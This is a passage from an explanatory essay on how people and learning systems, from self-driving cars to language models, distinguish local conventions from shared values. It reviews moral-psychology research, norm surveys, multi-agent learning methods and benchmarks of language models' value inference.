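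The second and third questions would give the car the information it lacks, which is how the supervisor would judge an act where the traffic or the law is different. She would presumably say that driving on the left would be fine in Britain, or at home if the government switched sides as Sweden's did, but that squeezing past a cyclist would be wrong in either case.

Her answer to the fourth question would be less helpful. Driving on the left in France is wrong because it could kill someone, and Turiel counts harm as a typically moral reason. A car that asked only for reasons would therefore be told about injuries both for driving on the left and for hitting a cyclist. In 2014, Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin distinguished harms that occur only because of an existing arrangement, which people could change by agreement, from harms that are intrinsic to the act. A head-on collision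 on the wrong side of the road is the first kind of harm, and hitting a cyclist is the second.

### Where the test runs into trouble

Turiel took his criteria from philosophers who were trying to define morality and never agreed on a definition. That leaves open why a judgment should count as moral if people hold it regardless of authority or country. One defence treats moral judgment like gold or water, whose essential features scientists discover by finding what the clear examples have in common. If judgments about obvious moral wrongs reliably show the pattern in the table's first column, and judgments about obvious conventions don't, then the pattern identifies a real psychological kind.

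Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues objected in 2007 that nearly all the clear examples had come from the schoolyard. They asked adults about more serious acts, such as whipping and slavery. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues ran a similar study in 2015. Both studies found large departures from the expected pattern, with people judging that the wrongness of some serious harms depended on authority, time or place. Critics have disputed the methods and analyses of both studies. Victor Kumar adds that a category can be real and still have exceptions, so its features need only occur together most of the time. According to the encyclopedia, the question is still open.

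Another criticism comes from anthropology. Richard Shweder and colleagues compared residents of a temple neighbourhood in Bhubaneswar, India, with Americans near the University of Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. The Americans saw nothing wrong with a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died, or with a widow who ate fish several times a week. The Indian participants judged both to be serious wrongs and seemed to treat them as moral ones.

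Turiel and colleagues replied that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Indian participants believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation, and that fish would stir the widow's desires and lead her to offend her husband's spirit. By this account, people in both places objected to harm but disagreed about what causes it. Similarly, a supervisor who wrongly believes that sounding the horn makes it safe to overtake on a bend may care as much about oncoming drivers as anyone else.

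Jonathan Haidt and colleagues tried to rule this reply out by asking people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether anyone was hurt. Their stories described acts meant to be offensive but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Many participants moralised these acts anyway, and social class made much more difference than country. But the researchers asked whether the person should be stopped or punished. Turiel rejects this test because people punish breaches of convention too. The researchers also left out the question about authority. In 2016 and 2020, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's and still found people giving the moral pattern of answers about acts they themselves called harmless.

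The way researchers ask about harm can change what they find. Shaun Nichols found that Americans thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it, even if the hosts allowed it. He concluded that when a rule is backed by strong feelings, such as disgust, people think it wrong to break the rule even with an authority's permission, whether or not anyone gets hurt. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the study in 2009 and asked whether the spitting had a bad effect on anyone, 71 per cent said yes, and those who did were more likely to think it wrong even with the hosts' permission.

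People can also see a rule as local while believing that no authority can cancel it. In a 1993 study by Larry Nucci and Turiel, Orthodox Jewish children said that an authority could not cancel certain religious rules, but did not apply the rules to everyone. A learner that sorted every rule into "moral" or "conventional" would have to misrepresent either the scope of these rules or whether an authority can cancel them. It would do better to record separately whether an authority can cancel a rule and where the rule applies. It could then use both answers without a settled definition of morality.

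Some philosophers doubt that there is a moral-conventional distinction to define. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, argues that moral judgment is not a distinctive kind of judgment. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, extend the doubt to norms in general. They propose that people keep following norms because of a mixture of mental and environmental causes that differs from norm to norm and person to person.

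The law can also affect moral judgment. PsyPost's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* reports on four experiments set in invented countries, in which people judged someone as less moral for an act if it was illegal there. The effect was strongest when the law and local social norms agreed, and was not significant when they conflicted. A supervisor in a country that fines drivers for close passes may therefore sincerely believe that close passes are worse than she would if they were legal.

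### Varying what other people do and expect

"Would it be wrong in another country?" is a vague question because one person may imagine different traffic, another different laws and another wider roads. Bicchieri's four-step method of measuring norms is more specific about what changes. It is based on her view that people follow conventions and social norms conditionally.

1. Ask people what they do and what they personally think is right.
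2. Ask what they think others do.
3. Ask what they think others believe one should do. Since the researcher already has everyone's own views, she can pay respondents for accurate guesses.
4. Tell short stories in which the behaviour and expectations of others vary, and ask what someone in that position would do.

The first three steps can reveal a norm that most people follow but few support. The surveys of female genital cutting mentioned earlier covered only the first step. The fourth step tests whether people's beliefs about others affect what they do. The table shows the answers expected from a driver who keeps right as a convention, waits in line because of a social norm and gives cyclists room because she values their safety.

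| In the story, other drivers... | Keep right? | Wait in line? | Give cyclists room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it and think one should | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do it but don't mind if others don't | Yes | No | Yes |
| Don't do it but think one should | No | No | Yes |
| Neither do it nor think one should | No | No | Yes |

If a second driver gives cyclists room only in the first row, she is following a social norm. The method can therefore classify the same rule differently for different people, which is necessary if the car's supervisors have different reasons for following it.

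But people's answers to stories may not match what they would do. Few drivers would want to admit that they would squeeze past a cyclist if everyone else did. Conversely, the Derung villagers described earlier kept dividing the harvest in the traditional way without fearing anyone's disapproval, so a survey that varied only expectations could easily have predicted a change that didn't happen.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

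Large surveys can show how much rules differ. The Global Study of Everyday Norms asked more than 25,000 people in 90 societies to rate 150 scenarios, which combined 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, kissing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations. Respondents also said whether the main problem, if any, was that the behaviour was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense.

The survey attributes much of the variation to how much priority a society gives to care, fairness and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. Societies that put care, fairness and liberty first tend to be more permissive in general, particularly about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that bothers other people in the situation.

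People in two societies could have different rules while agreeing about what is wrong with each act. Suppose everyone rates kissing in a library as 2 points vulgar and 1 point inconsiderate, and loud talking there as 3 points inconsiderate and not vulgar. In the first society, a point of vulgarity counts for 1 and a point of inconsiderateness for 0.5, so kissing is judged worse, at 2.5 to talking's 1.5. In the second, the weights are 0.25 and 1, so talking is judged worse, at 3 to kissing's 1.5. A visitor from the first society who was told off for talking in the second would already share the concern about inconsiderateness and would need to learn only that people there give it more weight.

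On this model, a rule can be local while the concern behind it is universal. But the survey can't separate conventions from values. Respondents rated how appropriate each behaviour is, and the survey didn't vary what other people do, so someone may have rated loud talking as inappropriate only because nobody around them does it. The sample is also limited, since most respondents were students.

### Language models and the two kinds of rule

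Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about what people find acceptable. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that the models can estimate American norms better than most Americans can.

Language models are much worse at predicting differences between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average rating of all 150 scenarios in each of the 90 societies. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies would be stricter about a given scenario, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33.

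The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking, possibly because people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity. Asking in the local language helped a little. But Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two groups, whether asked in English or Arabic. When the question named no society, the models' answers were closest, or in one case second closest, to those they gave for the United States.

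Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to elicit it. Either way, a system that underestimates the differences between societies is liable to apply a local correction too broadly.

An early study, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), had people compare explanations by GPT-4 and by humans of why certain acts were wrong. People preferred GPT-4's explanations, more so for moral wrongs such as punching a boy in the face than for breaches of convention such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. This doesn't show that language models can tell moral rules from other rules, because the researchers chose and labelled the acts themselves, so a model could do well without being able to sort them.

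*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines the internals of 14 small open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a word or so, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved morality, and others involved etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

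The researchers then studied attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They copied a head's output from one phrase of a pair to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed. In each model, they had already picked out the ten heads that seemed most responsible for moral verdicts. These heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on other kinds of norm. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

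The models could nevertheless tell the categories apart. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the raters' category the highest probability 81 to 92 per cent of the time. But in seven of the eight models tested, removing the internal signal for the category weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent, so information about the kind of norm contributes little to these models' verdicts on whether something is wrong.

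A model can use the same mechanism to judge both kinds of rule without being defective, since the supervisor's two corrections also sound alike. The difference between the rules should appear when the circumstances change, but Liga and colleagues did not ask their models Turiel's questions about whether an act would be acceptable with permission or in another country. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang, Bicchieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing models on how people feel and what they do when someone breaks a rule. That would help a model predict which mistakes will annoy a supervisor, but not tell whether the broken rule is local or universal.

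## Which learning methods keep local conventions apart from shared goals?

A programmer can build the distinction between a goal and a local habit into the learning algorithm. One way is to specify the goal and have the algorithm learn the habits from people's behavior. Another is to collect data from many partners or regions and have the algorithm identify what they share. Researchers have tried both, mostly in small simulated games.

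### Self-play with a few local observations

Self-play can settle on a convention that people don't use, and Other-Play deals with this by avoiding arbitrary choices. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) proposes a method for an agent that has to join a group that already has a convention. The method assumes that the programmer has a simulator and knows the goal, that the group has settled on an equilibrium, and that the agent has a few records of the members' actions.

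In a simple game, a computer could list every equilibrium and pick the one that best fits the records. Most games are too complex for this, so observationally augmented self-play uses the records to steer training instead. The agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. While the agent plays with its copies, the training program adjusts the policy to reduce this loss:

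loss = −(expected reward) − *λ* Σ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

The sum covers every recorded situation *s* and the action *a* that someone took in it, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent would take the same action. Lerer and Peysakhovich set *λ*, the weight on imitation, to 1.

A small amount of imitation can change which convention an agent learns. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they don't, and let *p* be the probability that the agent and its copies keep right. Self-play pushes *p* up or down with a force of 2*p* − 1, so training ends on the right if *p* starts above one half and on the left if it starts below. Records of people keeping right, with a total weight of 0.1, add an upward force of 0.1/*p*, which lowers the tipping point from 0.5 to about 0.36. If the weight is more than 0.125, there is no tipping point, and training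 leads to the right from any start.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a similar result for a simplified learning rule in two-player games where each player has more reason to follow a convention the more consistently the other follows it. Starting from the observed actions never shrinks the observed convention's basin of attraction (the set of initial strategies from which learning reaches that convention), and some observations enlarge it.

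Imitation can also create false equilibria. In the example with a weight of 0.1, an agent that starts at 0.2 gets stuck keeping right about 14 per cent of the time, which matches neither convention. Gradually reducing the weight to zero during training would prevent this, although Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a fixed weight caused no problems in their games.

The main test was a traffic game in which ten agents moved around a grid, each seeing only its own destination and the agents nearby. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. An agent moved into a group with the opposite convention scored much worse. The new method could learn which side a group kept to from 20 observations, two for each agent. An agent that only imitated those 20 observations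 drove badly, because they covered too few situations.

The method also worked when there were many more possible conventions. In a communication game, a speaker had 20 symbols for telling a listener which of three landmarks to go to, so at least 6,840 incompatible codes were possible. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, who needed to learn only three symbols, but it failed for the listener, who also had to navigate. Adding self-play let the listener succeed with relatively few observations.

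In a hunting game, two agents could each gather plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Self-play alone never led to joint hunting, because hunting is only worthwhile if the partner hunts too. Agents that also trained on a moderate number of observations of hunters often learned to hunt, so adding observations can lead agents to a convention they would almost never reach through self-play alone.

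A car trained this way could move to Britain fairly easily. Its programmer would keep the penalty for collisions, replace the French observations with British ones and train it again. But the programmer would have supplied the distinction between the goal of avoiding collisions and the habit of keeping right, so the algorithm wouldn't have discovered it. If the penalty covered only collisions with cars, only the imitation term would make the car give cyclists room, and the car could stop doing so as that term faded.

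### Larger simulations and written conventions

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to real road layouts in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They first trained a policy to copy 30 minutes of human driving, then trained a second policy by self-play. The second policy gained 1 point for reaching a destination, lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and was penalized when its action probabilities differed from the first policy's. This penalty applies in every situation the agent encounters during self-play, while Lerer and Peysakhovich's imitation term applies only in the recorded situations.

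In 10,000 new scenes where the other road users replayed recorded movements, the agent caused a collision 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for self-play alone and 1.6 per cent for a system that learned by imitation from 52 days of driving. But the agent left the road more often than with self-play alone, so the share of trips completed without a collision or leaving the road was almost the same, at 96.8 per cent compared with 96.7. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving, instead of a small one, to reward human-like behaviour during self-play.

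These methods separate habits from goals less clearly than the original did. The penalty pulls the agent towards everything the recorded drivers did, including which side of the road they drove on, how fast they went and how much room they gave cyclists. If the recorded drivers often squeezed past cyclists without hitting them, the agent would learn to do the same.

A programmer can also describe the convention in words. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) used language models that write a policy as a computer program and improve it through self-play. For the card game Hanabi, these agents received a written description of human players' conventions. They then played better than earlier methods when paired with a bot they had not trained with. Similarly, a car would learn which side of the road to use from a country's driving manual. But the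 manual would probably list that rule alongside the one about cyclists, without indicating which to keep after crossing the border.

### One module for the task, one for each partner

If nobody has labelled the habits, a learner can look for them by comparing partners. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, split an agent's policy into a task module, which it uses with everyone, and a separate module for each partner. With partner *i*, the probability of action *a* in situation *s* is

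*πᵢ*(*a* | *s*) = *g*(*a* | *s*) × *hᵢ*(*a* | *z*) / *Zᵢ*

Here *g* is the task module and *hᵢ* is the partner's module, which receives only *z*, the task module's summary of the situation. Dividing by *Zᵢ* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Splitting a network in two doesn't guarantee that each half learns what its name suggests, so the training procedure needs an extra penalty.

1. The agent plays with one partner, using the task module and that partner's module.
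2. The training program adjusts both modules to increase the reward.
3. It also penalises the task module for differing from the agent's average policy across all *n* partners. The penalty is Σ |*g*(*a* | *s*) − (1/*n*) Σ *πᵢ*(*a* | *s*)|, where the outer sum covers the actions and the inner one the partners.
4. The agent repeats this with the next partner, and goes through the whole list many times.

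Suppose a car trains with partners from several countries. Half keep right and half keep left, but all of them give cyclists room. The average policy keeps right half the time and always leaves a wide gap. The task module therefore learns to leave the gap but learns no preference for either side of the road, which the partners' modules learn instead. When the car meets a new partner, it keeps the task module and starts a new partner module, so it gives cyclists room from the beginning and has to learn only which side to use.

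If all the partners are French, the average policy always keeps right, so the task module learns to keep right as if that were part of the task. If the module gives keeping right a probability of 98 per cent, a British partner's module would have to favour the left by about 2,400 to 1 for the car to keep left 98 per cent of the time. Shih and colleagues let the task module change along with the new partner's module, so the car could eventually learn to keep left, but it would start with a strong tendency to keep right.

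The tests used three cooperative tasks. In the first, two players each pulled one of eight levers and scored only if they chose the same good one. In some situations only one lever was good, so the task determined the answer. In others several were good, so the players needed a convention. In the second task, one player could see a target pattern of a red and a blue block but could move only the red block, and had to use those moves to show the other player where the blue one belonged. The third was a small, one-colour version of Hanabi.

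The method generally adapted to new partners better than the alternatives, which included a single policy for all partners and separate modules without the penalty. It also did better than the unpenalised modules when the task changed but the partners stayed the same. For that test, the researchers froze the partner modules, retrained the task module with some of the partners, and then used it with the others without further training. They ran this test only on the lever and block tasks, with partners they had programmed to keep their old conventions.

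The researchers had 23 pairs of people play the lever game to see whether people keep their conventions too. After five tries at one set of situations, each pair moved on to a new set. Partners matched more often on their first try when the two good levers were the same as before than when the combination was new.

The agent in these experiments always had information identifying its partner and task. A self-driving car can usually detect which country it is in, but it may lack the information that a mountain district has its own custom for yielding. If its programmer treats the whole country as one partner, the car will average the district's custom with the behaviour of drivers on the plains.

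*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division among values. Its method learns what each value means in a given setting, such as how well a particular route serves it, and how much weight each agent gives that value. The researchers tested the method in a simulated firefighting task and on a choice of routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

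The method needs someone to list the relevant values first. If the list included safety and speed but not fitting in with other drivers, the method would have to attribute a preference for matching the traffic to safety or speed. It could also have trouble with values that rise and fall together. In the Shanghai task, correlations between the values made it harder to learn how much each agent cared about each one. Similarly, corrections from a country where everyone drives on the right can't show whether drivers prefer the right side or want to match everyone else.

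### Partners, regions and populations

People in conversation also have to tell local conventions from shared ones. When two people repeatedly describe the same odd shapes, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" soon becomes "martini". If a newcomer replaces the listener, the speaker goes back to a long description. Yet people eventually learn which words a whole community understands.

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the learner has beliefs about each partner and about the population that partners come from:

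*P*(*φₖ*, *Θ* | *Dₖ*) ∝ *P*(*Dₖ* | *φₖ*) × *P*(*φₖ* | *Θ*) × *P*(*Θ*)

Here *Dₖ* is what the learner has observed of partner *k*, *φₖ* represents that partner's conventions, and *Θ* describes how conventions vary across the population. Experience with one partner changes the learner's beliefs about *Θ*, and those beliefs shape what it expects of the next partner.

The same model can treat countries as partners. For each rule, let *θ* be the share of countries that follow it, and suppose that the learner starts out thinking every value of *θ* is equally likely. Once it has established that *m* out of *n* countries follow the rule, the chance that the next one does is

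(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

However many corrections the learner receives from France, its probability that the next country keeps right is 2/3, and so is its probability that the next country gives cyclists room, because France is only one country. Suppose the learner has data from eight countries, of which five keep right and all eight give cyclists room. The probabilities for a ninth country are then 6/10 for keeping right and 9/10 for giving cyclists room. After 48 countries that all give cyclists room, the second figure would be 98 per cent. The learner can then treat giving cyclists room as a rule shared across countries, but it still has to check which side of the road each new country uses.

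Hawkins and colleagues call this partial pooling and compare it with two simpler models. Complete pooling ignores differences between partners, and no pooling learns about each one from scratch. The table shows what each model would predict from observations of 1,000 drivers in each of the eight countries.

| | Drivers keep right in a familiar left-driving country | Drivers keep right in a new country | Drivers give cyclists room in a new country |
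|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete pooling** | 62% | 62% | Almost 100% |
| **No pooling** | Almost 0% | 50% | 50% |
| **Partial pooling** | Almost 0% | 60% | 90% |

To test the model, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn, describing abstract shapes so that the partner could pick them out. Descriptions got shorter as each pair kept playing and longer again when people changed partners, but people's opening descriptions got shorter from one partner to the next. Only partial pooling predicted all three results. People in the same group also came to use the same words, even when they weren't currently playing together, while different groups settled on different words. Practice might explain the shorter opening descriptions, but not the differences between groups.

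The model learns what people do, which may differ from what they value. Suppose that nine in ten drivers follow their country's usual practice, and the car arrives in the ninth country. If the first driver it sees is on the left, the chance that the country drives on the right drops from 60 to 14 per cent, which is the quick adjustment a newcomer needs. But if it sees two drivers squeeze past cyclists, the chance that people there usually give cyclists room drops from 90 to 10 per cent. That estimate of local practice may be accurate, but it doesn't justify the car squeezing past too.

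The formula also treats countries as independent, so it overstates the evidence from those that copied their rules from one another.

### Learning what a group punishes

Corrections often come from a whole group. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that can see every punishment in their group. They suggest that a shared database of sanctions, such as honks, could help cars adapt to driving customs that differ between cities.

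Each agent trains a classifier, a program that estimates how likely the group is to punish the behaviour in a given scene. The agent earns a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and in most of the experiments it loses twice that amount for punishing anything else. It learns to follow the group's norms because being punished reduces its reward.

In one game, agents planted and ate red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half got twice as much from green. All the agents would gain from agreeing on a colour, but they preferred different ones, and each had an incentive to eat rather than plant. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more reward on average than groups without it.

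Sometimes that colour was blue, which nobody preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned this pattern and strengthened it. An observer would see these agents punish anyone who planted red and might conclude that they valued blue berries. The classifier can't correct this mistake because it predicts only disapproval. It would learn to predict honking both when a car drives on the wrong side and when it passes a cyclist too closely, without separating the two rules.

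In the berry game, the researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, they let the classifiers keep learning, and the group's rewards rose early and then fell. This is possibly because once everyone obeys a norm, nobody is punished for breaking it, so the classifier gradually forgets it. A car that has learned to give cyclists room could have the same problem, because its supervisor no longer has a reason to mention cyclists. Freezing the classifier would preserve that lesson, but it would also prevent the car from learning the customs of the next city.

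### Inferring rules from what people give up

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, have agents infer norms without seeing any punishment. An agent assumes that the others have desires of their own but all follow the same norms. If someone passes up something they would want, that is evidence of a norm against taking it. For each possible norm, the agent applies Bayes' rule:

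new probability of the norm ∝ probability of the action if the norm exists × old probability of the norm

Suppose a self-driving car initially assigns a 5 per cent probability to a norm of waiting behind a cyclist until there is room to pass. Its model predicts that a driver in a hurry would wait 90 per cent of the time if the norm existed and 20 per cent otherwise. Each driver who waits multiplies the odds by 4.5, so after four such drivers the probability of the norm is about 96 per cent. This calculation assumes that drivers want only to get somewhere quickly. If they wait because they care about the cyclist, the car will still infer a norm, because its programmer left that concern out of the model of drivers' desires.

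Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated orchard. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from other agents' territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it got dirty. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible norms. After 300 steps, it had learned 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it adopted were real. Methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions of steps.

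Some of the false norms came from accidents of the environment. Because the cleaners did their job, the river was almost never more than 55 per cent dirty, and the newcomer inferred a ban on moving around when it was dirtier than that. Similarly, a self-driving car that never saw anyone overtake on a road with constant oncoming traffic might infer a ban on overtaking there. The newcomer also missed the real norm that farmers should pay their cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

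The researchers then tested whether norms would last as members of the group were replaced. Six agents had limited lifespans, and whenever one died, a newcomer with little belief in any norm took its place. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the duties died out even when agents lived for 600 steps.

Newcomers had fewer chances to learn the duties, because each duty applied to a particular role and a newcomer might have only one agent in that role to watch. Agents were also unsure which norms existed, so they chose a new set to follow every ten steps and often abandoned long tasks halfway through. If cars learned mainly from other cars, "keep right" would probably persist more easily than "leave room for cyclists", because cars meet other cars more often than they meet bicycles.

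Groups of learning agents that began with no established norms also came to agree on some. As with the blue berries, many of these served no purpose. An agent that joined later would find the useless local rules as well established as the useful ones.

### Does the method discover which rules are local?

Each of these methods relies on its programmer for part of the answer.

| Method | What the programmer supplies | What the method works out |
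|---|---|---|
| Observationally augmented self-play | The goal, and examples from the local group | Which convention the group uses to reach the goal |
| Separate modules | The identity of each partner and task | Which habits differ between partners |
| Hierarchical model | The boundaries between partners or regions | How widely people share each convention |
| Classifier of sanctions | A definition of punishment | What the group punishes |
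| Bayesian rule induction | People's desires and a list of possible norms | Which norms the group follows |

Only separate modules and the hierarchical model compare groups, so only they can discover that a rule is local. They still need data from places where the rules differ. For the car that has received only French corrections, observationally augmented self-play is the best choice if the programmer has described the goal well and can get a few observations of British traffic.

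Even with data from many countries, comparing what people do reveals only a rule's scope. A programmer could learn more by applying the hierarchical model to preferences instead of actions. As before, let *c* be what a supervisor gains from matching other drivers and *v* what she gains from driving on the right, whatever others do. Suppose that corrections from three right-driving countries give keeping right an advantage of 3.9, 3.9 and 4.2, and that corrections from three left-driving countries give it −3.3, −3.6 and −3.9. The averages are 4 and −3.6, so by the earlier calculation *c* averages 3.8 and *v* averages 0.2.

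The earlier two-country calculation required *c* and *v* to be the same in both countries. Here they can vary from country to country, as long as their averages are the same in right-driving and left-driving countries. The learner could then assume that drivers in a new country want to match each other, without assuming which side they drive on. But if people come to like the side they grew up with, *v* will be higher on average in right-driving countries, and the learner will overestimate how much people care about matching, no matter how many countries it has data from.

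## Do language models learn the surface habit or the value behind it?

The hierarchical model and the separate modules represent what people share in one part and what differs between them in another. A language model isn't divided this way. People correct it in ordinary words or by choosing one of its answers over another, and it has to infer which feature of the answer they cared about.

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of these doctors happen to work in family medicine. An assistant could infer that the patient wants clear explanations, and recommend any doctor who gives them. It could also infer that the patient wants family doctors, and steer the patient away from a specialist they need. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and tests which kind of inference language models make.

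### Splitting a value from a style

In each test, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. The user always prefers the option with one value and one style to the option with another value and the opposite style. The model then predicts which of two new options the user would choose when the styles are swapped between the two values.

For example, a user might keep choosing contract-review software that avoids harming people and adapts to whoever is using it. The rejected software corrects its past errors and always works the same way. In the test question, one program avoids harm but never adapts, and the other corrects its errors and adapts. The model has followed the value if it picks the first program and the style if it picks the second.

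The benchmark has eleven values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming others, and five are from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as security and tradition. The researchers used GPT-4o to suggest styles and kept 20 that crowdworkers had rated as shallow and widely applicable, with neither option better than the other. Combining values, styles and settings such as healthcare and finance gave 400 cases. Each case has ten questions at each of the three prompt lengths, for a total of 12,000 test questions.

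Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value only 30 per cent of the time on average. Their scores ranged from 23 to 40 per cent, so all of them did worse than guessing. The number of examples made almost no difference, with an average of 31 per cent for the fewest examples and 30 per cent for 20 or 40. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones from the same family in three of five comparisons, though the gaps were small.

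Ashkinaze and colleagues then tried two other prompts. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 per cent, and the models often mentioned the style in their explanations. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33 per cent.

### What a score of 30 per cent measures

A user who cares mostly about the value and one who cares mostly about the style would make the same choices in every example but answer the test question differently. As with "keep right" in a place where everyone keeps right, more examples can't show which kind of user made the choices, which may be why 40 examples helped no more than 5.

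The right answer therefore depends on the user, and the score reflects what models assume about people when the evidence leaves the question open. That assumption may be reasonable, because both values in each pair are good and few people would put avoiding harm ahead of correcting errors 40 times in a row, while many always prefer formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. They had people check that the options expressed the intended values and styles, but those people did not answer the test questions, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 30 per cent.

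More worryingly, the models still followed the style about two-thirds of the time when the prompt explicitly told them to follow the value. With that instruction, a model doesn't have to guess whether the user cares more about the value or the style. It only has to work out which value the user's choices have in common. The models could accurately match values to options when the researchers named the values, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring a value from a series of choices.

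The benchmark's styles are not conventions, since someone who likes formal language may like it whatever other people do. The benchmark also counts conformity and tradition as deep values. Models followed tradition 51 per cent of the time, more often than any other value. A model could learn that a user cares about tradition and still not know which of the user's traditions to set aside in another country.

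The benchmark also doesn't test training. Examples in a prompt don't change the model itself, and a model changed by training might generalise differently. OpenAI, for instance, used reinforcement learning to train a model on situations that call for good traits, and the model became more truthful and more open to correction. It improved in other domains even when the training data covered only one. However, the experiment didn't test whether a model can separate a value from a style that always accompanies it.

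All nine models in the benchmark date from 2024 or early 2025. Nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models, so the 30 per cent figure is best read as a finding about older models.

### When a remark spreads too far

People often correct language models with a general remark, such as "don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". A model may then drop emojis from messages to the user's friends too. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this overgeneralisation, found that it happened even when the prompt told the model to apply the remark only where relevant.

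Their remedy, called C3PO, turns one remark into a set of training examples. One remark in the study was an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation.

1. GPT-4 writes requests to which the remark applies, such as one for a basic queue in Python.
2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, such as a question about good C++ libraries for trees.
3. The program adds unrelated requests from an existing collection, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began.
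4. The model answers every request as it normally would, then revises its answers to the first group to follow the remark.
5. Training makes the revised answers more likely than the originals for the first group, and preserves the original answers for the other two.

The quantity that training reduces has a term for each group:

loss = *L*(prefer revised answers) + *λ*₁*L*(keep unrelated answers) + *λ*₂*L*(keep near-miss answers)

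The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B, a small open model, with 100 remarks, half from GPT-4 and half their own. In the table, the first score measures how much better the model followed a remark where it applied, up to a maximum of 1. The second measures how much its behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same, so 0 is ideal.

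| Method | Following the remark where it applies | Change where it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Remark in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Training on revised answers and on unchanged ones | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Training to prefer revised answers, without protecting others | 0.33 | 0.52 |
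| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO kept most of the benefit of putting the remark in the prompt and removed most of the spillover. The researchers also trained separate adjustments for two remarks and added them together. Across ten pairs, the combined model followed each remark about as well as a model trained on that remark alone.

But the method relies on the examples GPT-4 writes to define where a remark applies, rather than discovering this itself, and every remark in the study applied only in certain contexts. If a supervisor said only "keep right", GPT-4 might well produce a near miss about driving in Britain, because that difference is famous. It would be much less likely to produce one for the mountain district where drivers going downhill pull over, since few people have written about that custom.

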